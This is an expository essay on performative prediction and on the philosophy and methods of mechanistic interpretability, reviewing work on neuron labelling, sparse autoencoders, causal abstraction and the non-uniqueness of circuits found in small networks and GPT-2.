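Retraining aims at a model that fits the data produced by its own use, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. Such a model need not be the most accurate one available. In a numerical version of one of their examples, there are two equally large groups, and each person either does something or does not. Without any influence from predictions, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would do it. Predictions then push the groups further apart:

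| Model | Predicted rates | Actual rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Most accurate | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The model with the smaller error gets both rates wrong. It does better because its exaggerated predictions make individuals easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves a related result for forecasters. Some scoring rules reward honesty when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecaster can sometimes score better under these rules by publishing a forecast that will not come true. Someone who belongs to the system can therefore improve their accuracy by changing the system, and may have a reason to misdescribe it.

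Jumps occur in practice too. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Even without jumps, a stable model may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the task can be PPAD-hard, which roughly means it is as hard as finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

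Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. In the earlier election example, the outcome is 0.6 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.4 otherwise. If the pollster faces many such elections and tosses a coin before each one to decide whether to publish 0.499 or 0.5, the outcomes average 0.5, and no single forecast would have fitted them noticeably better in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that a common type of learning procedure leads to such a stable mixture however people respond to predictions. In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they greatly reduce the number of models that a company has to try out on the public first.

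This helps a company that wants to stop reacting to effects it caused itself, but each of the pollster's public forecasts is still wrong by about ten percentage points.

### Coming true and explaining

An account that comes true because people use it may still explain very little. In the 1970s, traders began to use the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recalls Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's finding that the model "made itself true" by shaping what traders did. After the stock market crash of 1987, prices moved away from the formula again. To the extent that prices had matched the formula because traders relied on it, the explanation for the match was the traders' behavior rather than the formula's assumptions about markets.

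The bank has the same problem with its borrowers. Suppose it charges everyone in one district a high rate because it expects them to default, and many of them do. Its forecasts are accurate, and retraining on its records will keep confirming them. But the bank cannot tell from those records whether the borrowers defaulted because they were bad risks or because the loans were expensive. It could find out by offering a lower rate to randomly chosen borrowers in the district.

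## What would it take to explain a neural network?

If the bank makes its forecasts with a neural network, it can look inside the forecaster, which it cannot do with its borrowers. Its engineers can print every weight, repeat any calculation exactly and change any number to see what happens. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi compare this position to that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental laws and can measure and move each atom at will. The physicist might still not know why it rains, just as the engineers might not know why the network made a particular forecast.

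Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable. Given the weights and the input, anyone can deduce the output by arithmetic, which is roughly what Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. A bigger network makes the deduction longer and harder to understand, but no less valid, so they still count it as an explanation. They think people are really asking for an explanation that is easier to understand.

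Complexity alone cannot stop something from being an explanation. An engineer can also use the weights to answer counterfactual questions, by running the network again with a different income or address for the borrower, which a record of the paths of gas molecules doesn't allow. But each run gives the answer to only one such question. The full calculation doesn't separate the few facts about a borrower that mattered from the many that did not, and nobody could grasp billions of multiplications in the way that Strevens thinks understanding requires. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, suggests that whether something is a black box depends on what we want to know about it. A network is often opaque to someone who asks why it makes a certain kind of mistake, even though it is transparent to someone who asks what it computes.

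### Three explanations of one mistake

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss a mistake by CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. There are at least three ways to explain this mistake.

One way to explain a neural network is by its training history. CLIP learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Pictures that contain writing probably often come with text that repeats it, so relying on the writing would have reduced the network's errors.

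Another way to explain a network is by its input and output. Someone could remove the label, for example, and check whether CLIP then recognises the apple, to find out which part of the picture mattered. Many methods automate this kind of test. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and highlights the features that most affected the answer.

The third kind of explanation describes the internal mechanism. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. If later parts of the network receive the same signal from a picture of a phone and from the word "phone", we would expect them to treat the two alike.

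These explanations answer different questions, so they do not compete. Training history explains how CLIP came to rely on writing, much as evolution explains why squid have giant axons, but it does not explain how CLIP processes the picture. Kästner and Crook argue that highlighting the label does not explain why CLIP relied on it, and that ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem in advance, whereas someone who knew about the neurons could have predicted it.

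Even so, researchers usually need to study behaviour before they can look for a mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025) object to treating the study of behaviour and the study of mechanisms as rivals. Researchers learn from behaviour what needs explaining, and unusual failures can help them decide between possible mechanisms.

### Labelling a neuron

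The simplest way to start explaining a mechanism is to give each neuron a short text label, such as "pets". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compare ways of scoring such labels. They say in a footnote that they use "explanation", "concept" and "description" interchangeably for the label. They define the label's goal as approximating, in a readable way, how strongly the neuron responds to each input.

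In their example, a neuron responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four possible labels get these scores:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
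| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Only the overlap identifies "pet" as the best label. Yet perhaps the most common method is to show people the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a label fits them. This method measures only the first column, so it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

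Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed both tests. The researchers regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be reliable.

Even a perfect label is mainly a description or, in Craver's terms, a phenomenal model of one neuron. It can help explain why the neuron responded to a particular picture, since the picture showed a pet and the neuron would probably not have responded otherwise. But it does not explain the network's answer, because it leaves out what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

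The word "feature" can hide this gap. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for something inside a network, such as a neuron or a pattern of activations, and for a property of the input, such as a curve. So finding that a network contains a "pet feature" could mean that part of the network responds to pets, or that the network uses the fact that a picture shows a pet.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

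Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often label the parts of a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, instead. They train it to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. They hope each position in the list, called a latent, will stand for one thing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this works only on networks that have learned something. They trained autoencoders on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three versions of these models with random weights, one of which kept the numbers the trained model uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word). For the largest model, each autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 262,144 latents, of which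 only 32 could be active for any one token.

For each autoencoder, the researchers had a language model write labels for 100 randomly chosen latents. They then showed it passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from each label whether the right tokens were marked. They also ran a control in which a token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

In the largest model, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's, while the control scored close to chance. The random networks did relatively worse in the smaller models.

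The labels from random networks made sense. In an untrained model, one latent responded to the word "papers", and its label was about written documents. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn to detect the word even though the network has learned nothing about its meaning. The control removed this regularity, which is probably why its scores fell sharply.

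Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. In the random networks, most latents still responded to only one or a few. The trained networks therefore had something the random ones lacked, but the average label score did not reflect it.

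Heap and colleagues' result is a problem only for people who treat a good score as evidence of learned computation. The label about documents may fairly describe when its latent is active, but the network had not learned any ability that the label could explain. The paper does not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks.

### What a network contains and what it uses

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something, such as the presence of a pet. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network represent it wrongly. Researchers test each condition in a different way.

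Researchers test whether a network's activations carry information about a property of the input by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a new picture shows a pet, the activations carry information about pets in the same statistical sense as the frog's nerve carried information about flies.

A powerful probe can succeed by doing the network's work itself. A picture's pixels contain all the information needed to recognise a pet, so a good enough probe could find pets in the pixels before the network had processed them. Researchers therefore often restrict themselves to linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, although they have never agreed on how simple a probe should be.

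To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and see whether the network gets worse at its task. This method, called ablation, can show that the network depends on the information, but it is less reliable when performance doesn't change, because another part of the network may have taken over. Ablation can also put the network into a state it never reaches normally, in which case a failure may show only that the researchers damaged it.

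Patching avoids some of this damage by using activations from another real input. Suppose a language model has to complete this text: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". If Juana gives the mango instead, the right answer is "Kristi". Researchers can run the network on both versions and copy some activations from the second run into the first. If the network now answers "Kristi", those activations carried information about who was giving the mango, and the network used it. The researchers have also made the network misrepresent the sentence, which is the third condition.

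A successful patch is much better evidence about a mechanism than a label or a probe, but it shows only that something in a certain place makes a difference, not what the network does with it.

### Testing a simpler algorithm

To explain the whole computation, researchers can propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a general theory of this method. It compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact nonlinearly. Under the theory, researchers can replace the small variables with a few larger ones, provided that changing a large variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the detailed system.

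For example, suppose that a network sees four items and has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. The right answer is yes for AABB and ABCD, but no for AABC. At least two algorithms give the right answers:

- The pair algorithm checks whether the first two items match, checks whether the last two match, and compares the results.
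- The storage algorithm keeps a copy of the first item and does all the comparing at the end.

The two algorithms give the same answer for every input, so ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them, but an intervention can. For example, we can run each algorithm on AABC, for which the answer is no, and replace its first intermediate value with the one it would have for EEFG. In the pair algorithm, that value is "the first two match" for both inputs, so the answer is still no. In the storage algorithm, the stored A becomes an E. The algorithm then compares E with A and B with C, finds that neither pair matches, and answers yes.

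Researchers then make the same swap inside the network by copying over the activations they think hold the intermediate value. They repeat this with many pairs of inputs, and the share of pairs for which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The right activations are hard to find because a network may spread one value across many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible calculation that rearranges the activations so that the value ends up in one place. They swap that part, then reverse the calculation. Usually the map is linear, and a program searches for the map that gives the highest accuracy.

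### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that performs it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some set of activations that would lead to it.

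The proof uses the map as a lookup table. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its pattern and look up the value that the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, the map can produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

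Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the matching task until it was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the accuracy for the pair algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network had finished using those values by then. With more powerful maps, the drop disappeared. The most powerful maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

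They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The algorithm checks which of the two people is the giver and names the other one. Only the larger models ever learn this task, yet the maps achieved 100% accuracy on networks of every size with random weights.

All these scores came from examples that the researchers had kept out of the map's training, so an ordinary test on new data did not reveal the problem. In a harder test, on sentences with names absent from the training data, the map's accuracy was low. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of finding the giver.

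By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the 410-million-weight model's own performance as it trained. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the information linearly, but admit they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even they may have learned part of the task. Other researchers have found good evidence that some networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss.

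Causal abstraction can still be useful, but the theorem changes what researchers have to report. High accuracy is evidence about a trained network only if the same kind of map is less accurate on a random one. Researchers who use linear maps also rely on a hypothesis about how networks store information, which needs its own evidence.

### Matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use four conditions to separate mechanistic interpretability from other ways of explaining a network:

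- **Model-level:** The explanation is about the network itself, and not the larger system around it. A chatbot, for example, also contains a program that chooses words from the probabilities the network produces.
- **Ontic:** It refers to things that are really in the network, and not just to ideas that help people predict its behaviour.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** It goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
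- **Falsifiable:** It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The training-history account of CLIP fails these conditions because it describes where the mechanism came from. It is still an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that other approaches are useless. The label "pets" refers to a real neuron and supports testable predictions, but it covers only one step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recognise that explaining a network may not be enough to explain a system that combines it with tools or other networks.

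They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states also match those of the network:

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for each layer i

Here sᵢ is what the explanation implies about the activations in layer i, and xᵢ is what they actually are. The pair algorithm and the storage algorithm are both behaviourally faithful to a network that performs the matching task perfectly, but they imply different intermediate states.

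This distinction is useful, but it can't be the whole standard. A complete list of the network's weights has perfect explanatory faithfulness, because it determines every activation exactly, but everyone already had that list at the start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it.

Comparing layer by layer also has a problem. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, point out that engineers can often spread one layer's computation over several layers or combine several layers into one. The number of layers is therefore partly a design choice, and the steps of a good explanation need not match the layers.

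A deeper disagreement is whether a network has a single right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. Williams and colleagues criticise the common assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. When researchers change the size of a sparse autoencoder, for instance, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Those who believe in a true decomposition see this as a failure to find it. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where cells and organs are both real parts of an animal, and which a scientist studies depends on the question.

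Descriptions at different levels can be true together, just as ion channels and whole-membrane conductances both belong in an account of the nerve impulse. But researchers have also proposed explanations of the same network that contradict each other, and a difference in levels does not reconcile those. A network contains causes, which someone has to give an account of, so it is also odd to say that it contains explanations. Erasmus and colleagues object similarly to philosophers who identify explanations with physical things. On that view, every existing network automatically has an explanation, which does not help people who are asking for one.

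### Choosing the better explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several traditions in the philosophy of science:

| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable. |
| Precision | It rules out much of what could have happened. |
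| Prior probability | It is plausible given what people already know. |
| Co-explanation and unification | It connects observations that other explanations treat separately. |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself. |
| Simplicity | It involves few things, or has a short description. |
| Fruitfulness | It also fits data that nobody had when they proposed it. |
| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that could fail. |
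| Hardness to vary | Small changes to it make it worse. |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks. |

They define most of these mathematically. Co-explanation, for example, compares the probability that an explanation gives to all the data together with the probability it would give if each observation were separate:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

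Suppose two neurons are each active for half of all inputs. An explanation that treats them as independent assigns a probability of 0.25 to both being active, so its co-explanation is log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.25), or 0 bits. An explanation in which they are always active together assigns that outcome a probability of 0.5, so its co-explanation is log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or 1 bit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification and general principles. They think compact proofs are promising. In this approach, researchers use their explanation of a network to prove that it will achieve a certain level of performance, and a better explanation should make the proof shorter.

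These virtues may not all indicate truth. Thompson quotes a comparison of a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer that always reads zero. If a network does something complicated, a simple account of it may be wrong. Simplicity is easier to justify as a condition for understanding, because people cannot follow an explanation that is too long. Accuracy and fruitfulness are more directly connected with truth, but the random networks show that even these depend on what one measures. The label about documents could accurately predict new activations without revealing anything the network had learned.

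Gauderis and colleagues try to turn the choice into a calculation. They measure how many bits it takes to describe what a network does by giving an explanation and then correcting its mistakes:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

Suppose one part of a network has 1,000 possible inputs, and each output takes 8 bits to write down. A complete table of the outputs takes 8,000 bits. If a 200-bit rule gets all but ten outputs right, we need about 10 bits to identify each exception and 8 to correct it, or about 180 in all. The rule and its corrections take about 380 bits, so the rule accounts for most of the table. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues propose to fix how much error is acceptable and look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

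They also require explanations to be compositional, meaning that people can work out what the whole does from an account of the parts and how they fit together. The meaning someone assigns to a part because of its place in the structure must match what the part actually does. Researchers may redraw the boundaries between parts if the network's behaviour stays the same, so they do not have to treat neurons or layers as the natural units.

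This addresses the problem of layers and gives researchers something to measure. But Gauderis and colleagues say that accurate accounts of the parts always add up to an accurate account of the whole, and this is guaranteed only if the accounts are exact. If an explanation is wrong by 0.001 at each of ten steps, and each step doubles the error it receives, the final error is about 1. Researchers therefore need to test the whole explanation too. They also have no objective measure of how hard a part is for people to understand. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty depends on the interpreter, and they rely on the hope that shorter descriptions will usually be easier to understand.

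### Can people put a network's abilities into rules?

All of this work assumes that there is something in a network that people could understand. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that for the most useful abilities of language models, there is not. The argument relies on a comparison with expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing experts and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. It runs as follows:

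- Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
- There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes what it does on every input.
- Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
- But expert systems have proved to be much weaker than language models.
- So there is no such set of rules, and whatever language models can do that expert systems could not is exactly what rules cannot capture.

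The historical premise is true of the expert systems that people built, but the argument works only if it is true of every possible set of rules. Astronomers failed for centuries to find simple rules for the planets' motions before Kepler found some. The failure of expert systems is evidence that certain rules are hard to write, not that they don't exist.

The failure of expert interviews is also evidence mainly about one way of finding rules. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", which explains well why the interviews did not work. But researchers can read a network's activations and intervene on them, which nobody could do with the experts.

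The argument also depends on what "human-readable" means. A language model is a program that follows rules, such as "multiply these two numbers and add the result to that one". Anyone can read each rule, and together the rules do everything the model does. If being able to read each rule is enough, then some sets of human-readable rules are as capable as a language model, and the premise about expert systems is false. If a person must also be able to grasp the whole set, Cheng may well be right that no set covers every input, but the reason would be the number of rules required and would have little to do with the history of expert systems. Cheng concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any skill, but says that writing it is impossible in practice.

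Cheng, citing Cilliers's work on complexity among other sources, gives the further reason that human language, logic and mathematics are discrete, while a network's numbers vary continuously and all affect one another. Having many variables is a real obstacle, but continuity is not, since the Hodgkin-Huxley equations fit on a single page and describe four quantities that vary continuously and affect one another.

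Cheng mentions a theorem that is a better basis for a limit. Under this theorem, any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. No short explanation can therefore be right about everything a large network does, but the theorem still allows a short explanation of most of what it does, or of one valuable ability. Gas laws also fail at extreme pressures, and the account of traffic jams in Nagoya does not predict what each car will do.

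The neurons in CLIP are a small counterexample to Cheng's strongest claim, that the explainable part of a model is only what expert systems could already do. People had not managed to write rules for connecting pictures of things with their written names, and researchers have explained part of how CLIP does it. Cheng accepts that partial explanations like this are worth having. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from almost the opposite conjecture, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of networks that have learned to generalise. Nobody has proved either view, and researchers will have to test how far each is right one ability at a time.

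Cheng concludes that we should make language models safe by limiting what they can do, for example by restricting their access to other systems, rather than relying on training to make them behave well. This advice does not depend on the argument about rules. Nobody can yet explain most of what these models do, and that is reason enough to be careful about what we let them control, even if someone can explain it later.

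## Do two analysts explain the same network in the same way?

Two people may explain the same network behavior differently. Hodgkin and Huxley accepted that very different equations could have fitted their measurements of the squid axon. Engineers can measure far more of a neural network than anyone could of an axon, so we might expect them to agree on one explanation.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria. They know of no earlier work on circuits in which the assumption that explanations are identifiable is explicit, but many papers refer to "the circuit" for a task as though there could be only one.

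Having several explanations is not always a problem. CLIP's training history and its internal mechanism both explain why it mistook an apple for a phone, but they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues therefore kept the behaviour and the method fixed and looked for conflicting explanations. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different parts of it.

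### Every explanation of a very small network

They trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections, so a computer could check every possible circuit. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. One way uses NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0:

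| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0.

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret its neurons. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what remained as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

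Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and tested each possible location by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms had mappings that passed every test, 159 in total, not counting those that were only narrower versions of others.

One circuit can have hundreds of readings. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another small XOR network, and the list suggests two reasons why a circuit can have so many.

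Two analysts can explain the same network differently, partly because activations have more than two levels and someone has to decide which levels count as 0 and which as 1. A neuron in the first layer of this circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. It is a NAND gate if we put the boundary at −0.003 and a NOR gate if we put it at 0.321. The other neuron in that layer behaves similarly. Half of the readings make the first neuron NAND and the second NOR, and the other half swap them.

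The other reason is less serious. NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so a later neuron that computes "NAND or NOR" has the same value for every input as one that copies NAND. The list includes both as separate readings. Its 24 readings contain only six different assignments of 0s and 1s to the neurons, each under four combinations of gate names. The average of 535.8 readings comes from the same method, so it probably also exaggerates how much the explanations differ. The six assignments still conflict, and a researcher could also distinguish "NAND or NOR" from "copy NAND" by forcing the two earlier neurons into the combination that no input produces.

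The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The 910,000 is an undercount because they skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

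Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, with no significant change beyond that. We would expect this reduction if a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform a very large number of tasks, so their circuits could be less ambiguous than those of a network that only computes XOR.

Using a larger network and realistic data does not by itself remove the ambiguity, though. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these.

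### Two circuits for the same sentences

One counterexample is enough to show that a circuit is not unique, even though nobody can check every circuit in a language model. In this kind of research, a circuit is usually a set of connections between components that each contain many neurons. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for counterexamples in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used sentences like the one in which Kristi gives Juana a mango, where the model has to name the recipient.

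Chen and colleagues had a program search for a small set of connections that could do the task while all the others carried nothing. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They had only 96 connections in common:

overlap = 96 ÷ 2,351 ≈ 4.1%

The 2,351 connections are those that appeared in at least one of the circuits. For eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. After 20 searches on the original task, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

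Chen and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible circuits. Under certain assumptions, the connections' contributions to the answer add together. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 connections from 40, so many of the totals must be almost equal. A small difference between totals matters only if it changes which name scores highest.

They also conclude that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. When they removed only the first circuit, the model chose the right name 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. The search can find two very different circuits that meet the usual criteria, but this does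 not establish that GPT-2 has two working mechanisms.

### Changing the analyst's settings

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits that differ, but two analysts who are both trying to find the right circuit might still agree. Whether they do matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale (August 2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether a second analyst with the same model and software would file a compatible account.

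Mahale identified seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to switch off a connection, how to score a circuit and how strictly to limit its size. All the options came from published software. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run, which used GPT-2 and the same naming task. One option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that satisfied the rule for choosing its size, and the rest produced none.

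A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mainly occupied and how spread out it was:

| Statement | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | 9.0% |

The probability that two randomly chosen circuits give different statements is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares:

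1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + …) ≈ 0.732

73.2% of pairs disagreed. Mahale emphasises that the two most common statements contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

Much of this conflict is between very large and very small circuits. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the statement "early layers, distributed", while about a third of all the circuits had only ten connections. The ten most important connections could be in late layers even if most of the 10,000 most important ones are in early layers. When Mahale compared only the layers occupied by circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed. This is a better estimate of how often the analysts would contradict each other, and that rate is still too high for an audit.

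Standardising any one of the seven choices did not end the disagreement. The scoring method mattered most, but 59% of pairs still disagreed when all analysts used the same one. The random seed, which determined the sentences the software sampled, made almost no difference.

The circuits did contain information about the model. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs produced different full statements, compared with 42% for randomly chosen sets of connections. At sizes of 500 to 2,000 connections, the random sets differed less often than the circuits, but only because a random set that large touches nearly every component and so almost always produces the same statement.

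Mahale studied only one model and one task. A replication on a Pythia model was preregistered, but Mahale had not yet run it when the paper appeared.

### Changing the words

Two months earlier, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. With five models and three samples of words for each of these five conditions, they extracted 75 circuits.

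A program found every circuit the same way, by removing each connection in turn and leaving it out if the model's output hardly changed. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by only 37% on average, but circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by only 38%. An analyst who saw only the first figure could easily infer that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

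To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections that appeared in only one condition, such as the rarest words, and measured how much this helped with each kind of word. In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73.3 points on the others:

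transfer = 73.3 ÷ 75.6 ≈ 97%

Transfer was between 81% and 97% across the five models. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly shared connections lacked. When the researchers copied internal states from a sentence with words in one band to a sentence with words in another, the model gave the answer that belonged to the copied state.

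A test might find no difference because it is insensitive. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case in which they knew there were two mechanisms. They trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start. In six of these networks, switching off different groups of components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The extra connections for one rule then did not help with the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms.

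Their results were similar on a grammar task that involved choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun. But calling the circuits interchangeable is a slight overstatement. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right about 92% of the time on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were right only 72% of the time on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That is plausible, but an analyst with only a common-word circuit would still miss something the model uses for rare words.

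### Can both results be right?

Mahale varied the analyst's settings, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the settings fixed for each model and varied the words. A method can be stable under one of these changes and unstable under the other. For example, an engineer who uses the same critical speed every morning may get similar maps of traffic waves on different days, although a different critical speed would change all of them.

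The circuits also differed in quality. In every Pythia model except the smallest, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's settings did not guarantee this, and the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of the examples, compared with 95% for the largest. Many of the disagreements may therefore have been between circuits that did not explain the behaviour well.

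Mahale anticipated the objection that different circuits might be doing the same thing, and checked whether they were right about the same examples. Accurate circuits agree often just by chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of examples:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but their kappa was only 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

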